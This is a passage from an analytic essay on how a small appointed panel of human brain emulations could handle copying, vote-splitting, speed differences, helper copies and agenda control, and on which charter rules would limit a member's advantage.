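Another possible rule is to divide a person's vote when she is copied. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could make exact copies of themselves, constitutions might require them to share their voting power with the copies, so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". A contributor to *Ideas wanted* had already described much the same scheme, in which everyone alive starts with one vote and anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", divides their voting power with it. The total number of votes never grows, so if copies start with their maker's opinions, the balance of opinion shifts only when somebody changes her mind. As worded, the scheme would also make parents give up part of their vote when they have children.

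Dividing a member's vote among that member's instances can give a different result from a single seat that follows their majority, but only if more than one member has copies. If Ada alone has copies, her fractions decide a motion only when her six colleagues divide three to three, and then the larger part of her vote wins, as it would with a single seat. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben each have three instances, two in favour of a motion and one against, while the other five members oppose it by three to two. The motion passes by four to three if each member has a whole seat, but fails by 3⅔ to 3⅓ if each of Ada's and Ben's instances has a third of a vote, because the fractional count includes the dissenting instances.

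A lineage could share one vote among its instances in two ways. It could recount after every fork and give each of its *k* instances 1/*k* of a vote, or each fork could split only the share of the instance that forks. Suppose Ada splits into two, and the second instance then forks. Under the recount, each of the three has a third, so the second branch controls two-thirds of the vote. If shares are split at the fork, the first instance keeps her half and the two newer ones have a quarter each. Splitting at the fork is safer because an instance who disagrees with her siblings can't gain voting power by copying herself.

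Instances could also gain voting share through deletion. If the survivors inherit a deleted instance's share, each of Ada's three equal instances could raise her own share from a third to a half by getting one sibling deleted. She might only need to persuade the sibling to stop running, and copies who regard deletion as unimportant might readily agree. If the share instead returns to the instance that forked to create the deleted one, that parent has the same motive.

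Alternatively, the share could lapse. Ada would then permanently lose part of her vote every time she made and deleted a copy, which would discourage casual forking. But she would lose just as much if a copy were deleted by accident, and her opponents, instead of the copy's siblings, would have a reason to delete her instances. It might be safer to suspend the share and return it only if an operator restores the deleted instance from a saved state. The siblings would then get no reward for a deletion, but outsiders would still have something to gain unless they knew that the instance would be back before the next vote.

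Theft is the most serious weakness. If any running copy automatically receives half the vote of the person it came from, Ada could steal a saved state of Ben, start it on her own hardware and have a copy entitled to half of Ben's vote. The stolen Ben may refuse to help her, but she controls the machine he runs on and can threaten, deceive or alter him until he agrees. One stolen copy of each of her six colleagues would add three votes to her own, giving her four of the seven votes and control of the panel. If the original and all copies instead split the vote equally each time a copy was made, two stolen copies of each of four colleagues would be enough, because each pair would hold two-thirds of a vote.

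To keep stolen copies from gaining votes, a share of a vote should pass only when its current holder authorises the transfer at a registered fork. A stolen copy then has no vote, although he is no less a person and did nothing wrong. The rule also makes dividing the vote much like having a named voter, since voting power now depends on who can give a valid authorisation, but dividing still gives a formal voice to instances who have come to disagree.

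### Waiting until copies differ

Some contributors to Armstrong's thread wanted to give copies full votes, but only after the copies had become different people. The simplest such rule is a waiting period. One contributor pointed out that parents may have children and teach them their values, yet the children cannot vote for 18 years. A wait would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again just after.

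It would also make packing much more expensive. Running six extra instances for a ten-minute vote uses one hour of computing at human speed, which costs *c* in the earlier notation. Running them for a year beforehand costs 52,560*c*.

If the charter counts the year in ordinary time, Ada can avoid most of that bill by starting the copies, pausing them and waking them a year later, unchanged since the day they forked. If it counts subjective time, an instance at a speed factor of 1,000 completes the year in under nine hours, though it costs about as much as before. Requiring both a calendar year and a subjective year would close these gaps.

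Even if the waiting period is measured well, each copy gets a full vote when it ends. With two allies, Ada still needs only two extra copies, and a member who holds a seat for many years can plan that far ahead. A year apart also doesn't guarantee that she and her copies will disagree about the ban. One reply noted that designers could make emulations that do not diverge, and that competition would favour them. Children tend to share their parents' politics even after 18 years of growing up as separate people.

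The panel might give a copy a vote only after she had shown that she had diverged from her original by some set percentage, but another contributor thought this requirement would be "too easy to hack". A copy can differ from her original in many ways, most of which have no bearing on how she votes. Testing the votes themselves would be more relevant, but if Ada's copy could join only by showing that she votes differently from Ada, the panel would be admitting her on condition that she is an opponent. Someone replied that a government that mandates such disagreement might as well dispense with voting and set the policy itself.

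Another suggestion was to wait until the copies had assimilated the values of the rest of the population. This drew sarcasm, then the more technical objection that a mind could learn to answer exactly like a typical citizen while hiding a program hostile to those values. It would be a bad test for the panel even if nobody cheated, because the reason for appointing seven different people was to include some who do not share the majority's values.

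### Discounting similar votes

A panel that cannot decide when a copy has become a separate voter could treat separateness as a matter of degree, giving similar voters less weight each and raising that weight as they grow apart.

Statistics supplies a natural formula. Suppose each copy's opinion is a number that varies from question to question with variance σ², and the opinions of any two copies have correlation *r*. The average of *k* such opinions has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, whereas the average of *n* independent opinions has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

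*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Copies' votes can be discounted for correlation, as survey statisticians discount responses from several people in one household. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.9 count as 10/9.1, or about 1.1 voters, so each would cast about a ninth of a vote.

| Copies | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

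Ada cannot get more than 1/*r* votes, however many copies she makes. Her lineage gets one vote when *r* is 1, and every instance gets a full vote when *r* is 0, so the rules at the two extremes are special cases of this formula. In principle, the formula is also fair to copies who become independent.

Its weakness is that somebody has to measure *r*, and Ada has an incentive to make it look small. If the panel compares minds directly, she can vary traits that don't matter to her, such as each copy's favourite colour, taste in music or style of argument, and leave their opinion about the ban unchanged. An honest fork would pick up some of this variety from experience, but a member who can edit herself could produce it in an afternoon.

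Voting records are only slightly harder to fake. When yes and no are equally common, the correlation between two voters is twice their rate of agreement minus one. Suppose only one motion in ten matters to Ada. Her ten copies vote together on that one and toss coins on the other nine. Any two of them then agree 55 percent of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.1. The discount for correlation therefore reduces their ten votes only to 5.3, even though they are unanimous on the motion she cares about. Alongside six ordinary colleagues, that is 47 percent of the total, so she needs just one ally to lift the ban.

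The formula can reduce the weight of honest members because they are usually right. If two members from different lineages each independently get 90 percent of questions correct, they agree 82 percent of the time. Their votes therefore have a correlation of 0.64, and the formula counts them as 1.2 voters. Correcting for this would mean measuring whether they make the same mistakes, but nobody has an answer key for most questions that reach the panel. It would be safer to apply the discount only within a lineage, but then the most it could do for Ada is give her more than one vote, based on evidence she can manufacture.

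One reply to *Ideas wanted* tried to discount duplicates without counting votes. Everyone would contribute some of their memories to a specially built leader, and the builders would remove or merge duplicate memories. Copies have nearly the same memories, so making more of them would add almost nothing. But a lineage could send its copies out to collect different experiences, and whoever merged the memories would have wide discretion. The scheme would also return power to a single ruler.

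For a panel of seven, the discount doesn't seem worth the trouble. It would require continual measurement and invite continual dispute, just to decide whether a lineage deserves slightly more than the one vote it already has.

### The copy's own claim to a vote

Each extra instance of Ada would be a person as well as a means for her to gain power. If Ada forks on Monday, then on Tuesday there are two people with the same childhood, abilities and memory of accepting a seat on the panel, but the charter gives only one of them a vote.

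Shulman and Bostrom's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination holds that beings who function alike and have the same experiences are moral equals, even if one was born and the other was copied. If Ada's moral status supports a claim to a vote, it is hard to see why her copy's does not.

Bradley and Saad discuss Emma, a fictional emulation whose makers do not let her vote, own property or make contracts. They argue that a rational agent like Emma has a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that govern her, and that excluding her plausibly wrongs her. They doubt that appointing an officer to speak for her inside the company would be enough, since she also lives under laws and markets that the company does not control. Representation might also be insufficient for a voteless copy whose only representative on the panel is the sibling who kept the seat.

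Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. In their example, which is close to the case of the panel, copies produced by illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, because this would reduce the incentive to make them and limit the damage if someone does. They compare other adjustments of rights to campaign finance laws, which restrict what billionaires can do with their freedom of speech. They also suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, much as a person today answers for what she did years ago.

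A limit on voting by duplicates penalises a copy for something her maker did. If the fork was voluntary, she at least remembers choosing it and knowing the terms, unlike a child or a stolen copy. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether people would accept the same rule for human beings with the same powers. Such a limit seems to pass that test, but it would fail if it left the duplicates without any protection.

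Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a compatible view by a different argument. They accept that artificial persons could be full persons with valid claims, but deny that this settles what those claims are. Rules of justice written for mortal, embodied people of roughly equal power may not suit people who can split, merge and restore themselves. They therefore think it is a mistake to extend human rights to artificial persons unchanged, but they do not say how many votes such a person should have.

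A state would struggle to act on any of this. It claims authority over everyone in its territory, and the right to vote is supposed to follow from living under its laws. It cannot choose its population or ask each new adult to agree to the constitution first. Any exception it makes for copies recalls earlier exclusions by race or sex. But granting rights also carries a risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that some rights for digital people could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power.

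A seat on a small appointed panel is more like a judgeship than a vote in an election. A judge's identical twin has the same moral status as the judge and the same right to vote for a parliament, but no right to be a judge. A copy of the judge would have a stronger claim than the twin, because she would also have all the judge's training and experience. But many qualified people never become judges, which isn't generally thought to deny their equality. If the panel refuses a second seat to Ada's lineage, it treats her copy as it treats everyone else who was not appointed.

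Because there are only seven lineages, the appointing authority can also settle the terms in advance by asking each candidate, before the scan, whether she accepts that any copies of her will have no seat of their own. If she agrees, every later instance will remember agreeing. But Bradley and Saad warn that agreeing once does not guarantee agreeing later if a mind changes greatly in between. A copy who has lived apart for ten years may reasonably feel that someone else made the promise. Bostrom and Shulman also think that consent alone cannot protect people who copy themselves into an underclass.

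She can still have other protections that do not add to Ada's power over the panel. The charter could forbid deleting her against her will, give her a share of the lineage's income and let her leave the panel's service. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a right to exit certain conditions permanently, which would bar anyone from reloading a copy who had objected to being reloaded. The paper adds that almost nobody has worked out what legal protections digital people should have, so these are starting points at best.

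The analogy with a judge weakens as the panel's authority grows. A copy who lives under the panel's decisions has an interest in influencing them, and so do the billions of other people without a seat. If those people have some control over the panel, perhaps by electing or dismissing its members, the copies have a claim to take part too. Ada could then try to pack the electorate with her copies instead of the meeting, since the electorate would not be limited to a list of seven names.

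## How running faster and using helper copies shapes a discussion

Suppose the panel gives each lineage one seat and enforces the rule perfectly. Ada then has one vote in seven and cannot get another. She still wants the ban lifted and has money for hardware, so she can buy more hardware to do more thinking.

### Thinking time in sequence and in parallel

The thinking a lineage can do before a meeting is

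*T* = *k* × *s* × *t*,

where *k* is the number of instances, *s* is their speed factor and *t* is the ordinary time available. If Ada spends a one-day recess running alone at 100 times human speed, she gets 100 days of continuous thought. If she instead starts ten helper copies at 10 times human speed, they also get 100 person-days between them, but each lives through only ten days. With a hundred copies at human speed, nobody gets more than a day. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, all three arrangements cost 2,400*c*.

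Because the two factors multiply, the total can become very large. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that even one uploaded brain could become a vast population of extremely fast thinkers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. They think humanlike digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than we do, given enough hardware.

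Equal totals of working time are not equally useful, because some work has to happen in order, such as learning a field, building an argument in which each step depends on the one before, or putting a draft aside and returning to it with doubts. Other work is easy to divide. Ten helpers can read ten reports, check ten sets of figures or look for ten kinds of objection at the same time.

Suppose a job takes *W* days for one person at human speed, and helpers can share out a fraction *p* of it. With *k* instances at speed factor *s*, it takes

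(*W*/*s*) × (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

days of ordinary time. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. Say that a thorough report on the ban would take 40 days, 30 of them for reading and checking that helpers can share and ten for working out the argument.

| Arrangement | Ordinary time to finish |
|---|---|
| One instance at 100 times human speed | 9.6 hours |
| Ten instances at 10 times human speed | 1.3 days |
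| A hundred instances at human speed | 10.3 days |

Only the single fast instance finishes within the recess. The formula also overstates the helpers' speed, because it ignores the time they spend telling one another what they found. Ada cannot absorb their memories, so she has to read ten summaries, and at the meeting she knows only what the summaries contain. If she had done all the work herself at high speed, she could answer a follow-up question from memory.

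Copies are better than speed when the work involves slower people. An hour's conversation with Ben takes an hour however fast Ada runs, and at 100 times human speed she would experience it as about four days, mostly spent waiting. One instance would need six hours to talk to all six colleagues in turn, but six instances could do it in one hour. Copies may also be cheaper when Ada already runs very fast. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of running faster to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first, then more steeply as hardware approaches its limits.

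Ada would therefore probably use both, with one fast instance to plan and short-lived helpers for the rest. Hanson expects a similar arrangement in ordinary emulated offices, where managers run fast because fast workers can coordinate more tasks, and "spurs" do most of the work. Spurs are copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it finishes. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the lineage loses whatever the spurs learn from the task.

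### How preparation becomes influence

Someone has to turn a vague wish to reconsider the ban into a written proposal. Ada can circulate one, with costings and draft clauses, an hour after the subject comes up. Every choice she made in it stays unless someone notices it and takes the trouble to argue against it.

Ada can also have a reply ready for every objection. At 100 times human speed, a five-second pause gives her more than eight minutes to think, and a ten-minute break gives her nearly 17 hours. Her helpers can draft replies to the fifty most likely objections before the meeting starts. A fluent reply may still be wrong, but Ada wins if Ben doesn't see the flaw until after the panel votes.

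Rehearsal would make Ada more persuasive. Her helper copies could play each colleague while she tries different openings, although a copy of Ada playing Ben knows only what Ada knows about him. Rehearsing with a stolen copy of Ben would work far better, so members have another reason to guard their saved states.

Private talks may matter more than the meeting itself. Once six helpers have compared notes, Ada knows roughly what each colleague would accept, while each colleague knows only about their own conversation. The helpers might also promise incompatible things to different people, and the colleagues would discover this only if they talked to one another before the vote.

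Hanson describes a "safe" that would make such talks more powerful. Two people each put a short-lived copy of themselves into this sealed environment, and only one bit of information can leave. If Ada says she has secret evidence about the banned technology, her copy can show it to Ben's copy, and the bit indicates whether Ben's copy agrees with her. Ben then knows whether the evidence would persuade him, but he doesn't learn the secret. This could be a good way to handle dangerous information. But Ben can't tell from the bit how his copy was persuaded, and he ought to worry if Ada's copy had rehearsed a hundred arguments and ran ten times as fast as his.

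Helpers could also pose as outside experts. Hanson expects nepotism within a clan to be a worse problem for emulations than family nepotism is for us, and he thinks it might undermine professional experts enough that people rely on them less. If three specialists praise Ada's report, the panel would want to know whether any of them is a copy of Ada.

Hanson expects faster emulations to have higher status. He thinks speeds will cluster at levels about eight times apart, creating something like social classes, and that rulers will run fast. He also considers it feasible to weight votes by speed, although checking everyone's speed would require intrusive monitoring. In the competitive economy he imagines, running fast may show that someone thinks a person's time is worth paying for. On an appointed panel, it may show only who has more hardware, but members who are used to deferring to fast people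 elsewhere might still defer to them there.

### Speaking time and leadership in human groups

There are no emulated committees to study, so the nearest evidence comes from human ones, mostly small groups set up for experiments. These studies fairly consistently find that the people who talk most tend to emerge as leaders. The strongest version of this idea is the babble hypothesis, that who emerges as leader depends on how much people say and not on how good it is.

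The correlation between speaking time and leadership is easy to find but harder to interpret, since people may follow Ada because she talks a lot, or she may talk a lot because they already follow her. In *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020), MacLaren and colleagues found that speaking time still directly affected who emerged as leader after they accounted for intelligence, personality, gender and the possibility that leadership and talk influence each other.

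In *Signaling with babble?*, a newer experiment, Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues tested the same idea with video calls. According to Louisiana State University's summary, *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), they put 198 students into 38 teams and gave each team a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Each member's role came with information that nobody else had, such as a weather forecast or a climber's medical condition, so everyone had a reason to speak. The researchers assigned the roles at random, measured speaking time from the recordings and asked members who had led. Those who spoke more were more likely to be seen as leaders.

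The researchers randomly assigned roles but not how much each person talked, so the causal claim still depends partly on statistical assumptions. They also could not establish whether talking steadily has a different effect from talking in bursts. That matters for a panel member who says little for twenty minutes and then gives a perfectly prepared speech.

When a person speaks seems to matter too. *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams* divided each discussion into fifths. A person's share of the talk in the first fifth accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in how often others chose her as a leader, compared with about 9 percent in the third and fourth. The people who emerged as leaders started the conversation but did not go on to dominate it.

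In *Social bonding in groups of humans selectively increases inter-status information exchange*, 176 groups of three each elected a leader within a four-minute session. The winners had spoken moderately longer (a standardised difference of 0.63), but they also reported a greater wish to lead, so ambition may partly explain both why they talked more and why they won. Ada also wants to lead, so this possibility does little to reassure her colleagues.

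A chair who gives each member equal time can stop Ada from talking more than the others, but she will always be ready to speak first, and she can also do well by waiting. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) reports computer simulations in which a person who stays quiet at first, listens to everyone's estimates and then offers a revised one looks more accurate than she is. The others then give her more weight in later discussions. The simulations also reproduced the familiar advantage of speaking first. An ordinary member has to choose between these advantages, but Ada could get both by circulating the first draft, staying silent through the discussion and then speaking last. She would have about a day to prepare for every fifteen minutes that the others talked.

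All this evidence comes from short tasks, often among people with no reason to distrust one another. Emerging as the leader of a simulated climb takes less influence than getting a ban lifted, and members who have worked together for years may know that one of them talks too much.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tested the number of voices separately from the amount of discussion by placing one language model among six other agents whose answers the experimenters controlled. Increasing the number of agents who shared an opinion raised the model's conformity more than lengthening the group's discussion history did. If people behaved similarly, Ada would gain more from several supporters who seemed independent than from repeating herself. But language models may conform for reasons unrelated to human social pressure, so the experiment is weak evidence of what emulated people would do.

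### Controlling the agenda

The classic study of agenda control, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), describes a flying club that had one meeting to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote from a few hundred remaining options. Plott and Levine, who wrote the study, were club members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not know how wide that range was. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) adds that the effect is clear in experiments that severely restrict conversation among committee members. This is a serious qualification for a panel whose members can talk all week.

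*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in a wide range of problems, looking ahead does not protect voters from an agenda setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Theorists used to think that looking ahead protected voters fairly well. An agenda setter can lead short-sighted voters almost anywhere, but far-sighted voters limit what she can get if she has to fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance.

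Their example has four policies, and it also works for a panel of seven. Suppose the panel can keep the ban, license one laboratory, license several, or lift the ban completely. The members rank these options as follows.

| Members | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Lift | Several | One | Keep |
| Ben and Carla | Keep | Lift | Several | One |
| Dev and Elsa | Several | One | Keep | Lift |
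| Femi and Grace | One | Keep | Lift | Several |

All six of Ada's colleagues would rather keep the ban than lift it. But Ada can get it lifted if she alone makes proposals, there are three votes before a deadline, and everyone knows everyone else's ranking. At each vote, the panel chooses between her proposal and the current policy, and the winner becomes the current policy for the next vote.

The explanation starts with the last vote, when Ada will propose whatever she likes best among the options that a majority prefers to the current policy. If the ban is still in place, she proposes licensing one laboratory. If the panel has already licensed one, she proposes licensing several, and if it has licensed several, she proposes lifting the ban. Each proposal passes five votes to two.

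Suppose two votes are left and the ban is still in place. Ada proposes licensing one laboratory. Her colleagues can see that the panel will license several laboratories in the last vote if they agree now, and one if they refuse. Five of the seven members prefer several, so the proposal passes. By the same reasoning, if the panel has already licensed one laboratory and two votes remain, it ends up lifting the ban.

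At the first of the three votes, Ada again proposes licensing one laboratory. Accepting the proposal will lift the ban, but the panel will end up licensing several laboratories if it rejects the proposal. Ben, Carla, Femi and Grace dislike that outcome even more than lifting the ban, so they vote with Ada.

The six could try to save the ban by promising one another to reject every proposal. But Dev, Elsa, Femi and Grace would break that promise at the last vote, because all four would rather license one laboratory than keep the ban. The six would need a veto or some way to make the promise binding.

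The general theorem depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability: for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there must be an alternative that she and a majority of voters both prefer. If the condition holds and there are enough rounds, she gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium. If it fails, she sometimes cannot get a policy close to her favourite. A plain choice between keeping and lifting the ban fails the condition whenever a majority wants to keep it, so Ada would have a reason to complicate the question by adding options or attaching money. Ali and colleagues prove that adding money transfers makes any problem manipulable under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. Under simple majority, three rounds are then enough for the setter to get her favourite policy.

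The deadline also matters. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with earlier models in which talks can continue forever, and the unlimited chance to reconsider severely weakens the agenda setter. She therefore benefits from finding excuses for a deadline. Members should probably be suspicious if Ada keeps giving new reasons why the ban must be settled this week.

An ordinary charter would not make Ada the sole proposer, but her speed could nearly make her one. After each vote, somebody has to write a workable proposal that fits the new situation, and Ada can do that during a coffee break. She would learn the rankings that the theorem assumes she knows through her private talks. Her control would be much weaker if colleagues could propose short amendments, since one like "license no laboratories this year" takes little preparation.

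Her colleagues might not punish her for this. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of proposals one after another. Chairs who could choose the order arranged it to suit themselves. Other members punished them only weakly, because the chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. Ada could do many favours with a staff of helper copies.

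### What holds a fast member back

The most obvious limit is money. Running at 100 times human speed for a week costs 16,800*c*, nearly 17 times the bill for all six colleagues at human speed. If the LessWrong memo about AI timing is roughly right about how slow early emulations would be and how many chips each would need, the advantage would also be small at first, and ten helper copies might fill a large data centre. But hardware usually gets cheaper, and a single day at high speed before an important vote costs far less than a week.

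Extra preparation probably brings less and less benefit, but it's hard to say how quickly the benefit falls. If every doubling of preparation improved Ada's case by the same amount, going from one day to 100 would give her between six and seven of those improvements, and going from 100 days to 1,000 would add only about three more. No data supports that assumption. Her case might stop improving after a week, or she might find the decisive argument on day 90.

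*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) offers a hint about the effect of extra copies. It compared groups of three and five language-model agents, all running the same model, on versions of a logic puzzle. Discussion raised the average score by 0.068 in groups of three and 0.078 in groups of five, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that started with a wrong answer corrected themselves more often in groups of five (38.7 percent of the time) than in groups of three (35.1 percent), probably because the larger groups had more turns. However, a puzzle with one right answer is very different from a political decision, and the two extra agents had no separate tasks, whereas Ada would want to give her copies separate tasks.

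Thinking also cannot replace evidence that takes time to gather. If the panel has ordered a week-long test of whether the banned technology can be contained, Ada, running at 100 times human speed, will experience the wait as nearly two years. She could spend that time developing theories that the result then refutes.

For the same reason, speed isolates her. By the next weekly meeting, a remark Ben made at the last one is, for her, almost two years old. During that time, her only company would be her own helpers and anyone else who runs as fast. The helpers might be poor critics. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve language models on nine tasks. A wrong majority swayed a model about 14 percent of the time when the majority was labelled as part of the model's own group, and about 3 percent when it was labelled as part of the other group. When the models reasoned before answering, the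 figures were about 7 and 4 percent. These were language models, not people, and the groups were only colours, but someone who spends two years with only copies of herself could well come back surer of her view without having tested it properly.

Ada can avoid much of this by slowing to human speed, since Hanson expects emulations to be able to change their speed temporarily. But she loses the advantage of running faster while she is slowed down.

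A member who runs faster also ages faster. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to a particular environment, lose flexibility with experience. He expects emulations to become uncompetitive with younger ones within a few subjective centuries and to retire. If "a few" means 300 years, a member who always runs at 10 times human speed reaches that age after 30 years of ordinary time. At 100 times it takes three years, and at 1,000 times about 16 weeks. A member who runs at 100 times human speed one day a week and at normal speed otherwise would reach it in about 20 years. The figure of a few centuries is Hanson's extrapolation, since no human brain has lived that long.

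Long before retirement, ageing could change how Ada behaves on the panel. Hanson expects older emulations to be more trusting and agreeable and to lie less, which would make her a more pleasant colleague. But after living a century since her appointment, she might be too inflexible to persuade, and she would no longer be quite the person the authority chose.

Ageing only weakly limits Ada, because she can get a lot of thinking done without growing much older. If a helper copy works for 100 subjective days, writes a report and stops, Ada ages only by the hours she spends reading it. She could also spend the 100 days working at high speed herself, write herself a letter and restart from the previous day's saved state. Either way, she has the written result but no memory of the work. So ageing limits the long, continuous thought for which speed is most useful, but it hardly restrains a member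 who relies on short-lived helpers.

### When speed helps the panel

Human committees have staff because members cannot read everything, and a member who runs faster than the others could do the same work. She could summarise the evidence, check the arithmetic in everyone's proposals and find clauses that could cause trouble in ten years. She might also change her own mind, because if she wants to find out whether she is wrong, she is more likely to do so by spending 100 days on a question than by spending an evening on it.

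Most of the gain from Ada's work comes from improving her colleagues' judgement rather than replacing it. In the earlier example, where Ada was right 80 percent of the time and her colleagues 60 percent, letting her decide was only slightly better than an ordinary vote. But if her report helps each colleague reach 70 percent by their own judgement, the panel is right about 89 percent of the time. That figure is optimistic, because six people who learned from one report will tend to share its mistakes, but the panel can still make a real gain.

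On the ban, though, Ada has a preferred outcome, and if her colleagues simply vote as she does, she holds seven votes after all.

A good staff works on the questions its committee asks, writes up even the options it dislikes and answers to every member, whereas Ada's helpers work for her. They would be more like a staff if Ben could give them assignments and question them without Ada present, and if she had to circulate their findings against lifting the ban along with those in favour. Her colleagues would still need time to check the work. At 40 pages an hour, a 400-page report takes ten hours to read, however quickly Ada produced it. Checking a calculation is usually easier than doing it, but noticing what a report leaves out can take nearly as much work as writing another one.

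A fast member would be most valuable in an emergency. If the panel has an hour to respond to a laboratory accident, Ada, running at 100 times human speed, has the equivalent of four days to study it, but her colleagues have almost no time to check her advice. They might reasonably follow a recommendation to close the laboratory until the next meeting, but they would have much less reason to agree if she said the emergency required lifting the ban.

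## Equal clock speed and other limits on thinking time

If Ada gains influence by having more time to think than her colleagues, the obvious remedy is to run all seven members at the same speed. The charter has to define "speed" before the panel can adopt that rule.

### What has to be equal

Manufacturers describe a processor's speed by its frequency, the number of cycles it completes per second. Giving every member the same processor would not make them equal, because some emulations need more computing than others to produce the same stretch of thought. If a machine performs *R* operations per second and an emulation needs *C* operations per simulated second, its speed factor is

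*s* = *R*/*C*.

Suppose Ada's modellers found an efficient way to simulate her neurons, so she needs 10¹⁸ operations per simulated second, while Ben's model tracks more of the brain's chemistry and needs 10¹⁹. On identical machines that perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, Ada runs at human speed and Ben at a tenth of it. In the week between meetings, she experiences seven days and he experiences less than 17 hours. The panel has to give Ben ten times as much hardware as Ada to make their speeds equal.

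Equal speed means that every member's emulation simulates the same amount of brain time in any given period of ordinary time. An emulation runs in small steps, each covering perhaps a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, so the host can measure its speed by counting steps.

Equal average clock speed is not enough, because Ada could run at ten times human speed during a one-hour meeting and still average human speed over the week. She would use ten of her 168 subjective hours in the meeting and run about 5 percent slower for the rest of the week.

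A simulated second also has to mean the same thing for everyone. If Ada's engineers halved every delay in her model, so that her neurons fired and recovered in half the time, she would think roughly twice as fast while the step counter still showed a speed factor of 1. The charter could define the second by the timing of the model built from each person's original scan, and treat any change to that timing as an edit to the mind. Carla may still think faster than Dev under this rule, because it preserves differences that existed before they were scanned.

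### Moving everyone forward together

During a meeting, a shared scheduler, a program that decides when each emulation may run, could keep the members at nearly the same point in simulated time. It divides the meeting into slices of, say, a tenth of a simulated second. Each emulation computes its own slice and waits for the others. When all have finished, the scheduler passes what each member said and did to the others and starts the next slice. This waiting point, called a barrier in parallel computing, stops any member from getting more than a tenth of a simulated second ahead.

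The panel runs only as fast as its slowest emulation. If six emulations each compute a 100-millisecond slice of subjective time in 80 milliseconds of ordinary time and Ben's takes 125, the whole panel runs at 0.8 times human speed. The members wouldn't notice the difference, since everything around them slows equally. The scheduler can also pause everyone by withholding the next slice, and a document that arrives during the pause then reaches all seven at the same subjective moment.

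One stalled machine can also stop the panel. If Ada wants the ban to lapse on Friday as scheduled and can make her emulation hang on Thursday, she gets her way without a vote. The scheduler could continue without her after a time limit, but then anyone who could slow down Ben's machine could remove him from the debate. Where the panel controls its own deadlines, it would be safer to pause them while the panel is stopped.

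Distance limits how fast the members can run together. Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals must arrive faster than the participants can react. At human speed, the corresponding limit is about 15,000 kilometres, so the members could run in data centres on different continents. But if one member is 3,000 kilometres from the scheduler, a signal's round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds. The panel can then complete at most 50 slices per second, which limits everyone to five times human speed. A much faster panel would have to keep all its hardware close together, where a single host could more easily control it.

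### What equal speed leaves open

Equal speed restricts long, continuous thought. The report on the ban in the earlier example took 40 days of work, including 10 that helpers could not share. If everyone runs at human speed, Ada cannot finish it between weekly meetings, however many helper copies she starts. Given two weeks, she could finish it with eight instances. The rule does not limit work that divides easily, such as checking figures or talking to six colleagues at once.

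Ada could also skip sleep. A faithful emulation would presumably get tired as the original person did, so a member who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 of the 168 hours in a week. Ada could instead work for 16 hours, leave herself notes and restart from that morning's saved state, using the same method that lets her avoid ageing. Repeating this would keep her awake for all 168 hours, 50% more than her colleagues, without exceeding human speed.

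Saved states would help Ada in meetings too. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which at human speed is at least 2,016 saved states a week. Ada could choose one in which she was rested and in a good mood, and start every meeting from it while her colleagues were still tired from the last one. But she would forget any argument she had heard since that state was saved, even one that had begun to change her mind. She could read about it in her notes, but they might not present it fairly, because she would have written them while trying to win.

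A speed meter would not detect any of this, so the panel needs a separate rule on continuity. Each member would enter a meeting remembering the previous one and having slept as long as the others, and operators would use saved states only after a failure. If Ben's machine failed during a debate, the operators could restore him from a state saved a few minutes earlier and give him a transcript of what he had missed. They could also return all seven members to the same moment, but that would erase what the others had just learned, and any member with a helper watching from outside could find out how the debate had gone the first time.

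### Stronger limits on preparation

A time budget would cover both speed and helper copies. Each lineage would get the same number of subjective hours between meetings, totalled across all its instances, including deleted ones. With 168 hours, Ada could run alone at human speed all week, run ten instances for 16.8 subjective hours each, or run one instance at 100 times human speed for about an hour and 40 minutes.

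Since a subjective hour costs about *c* at any speed, a member's hardware bill gives a rough check on the hours they have used. The limit should still be set in hours rather than money, because a member with a more efficient emulation gets more thought for the same price. Unused hours should expire. Otherwise, Ada could suspend herself through nine weeks of minor business and spend 1,680 hours preparing for the tenth vote. Even with such a limit, members would need to run at equal speed during meetings and short recesses, when a burst of fast thinking is most useful. The panel would also need a rule for human assistants and ordinary software, whose work uses no emulated time.

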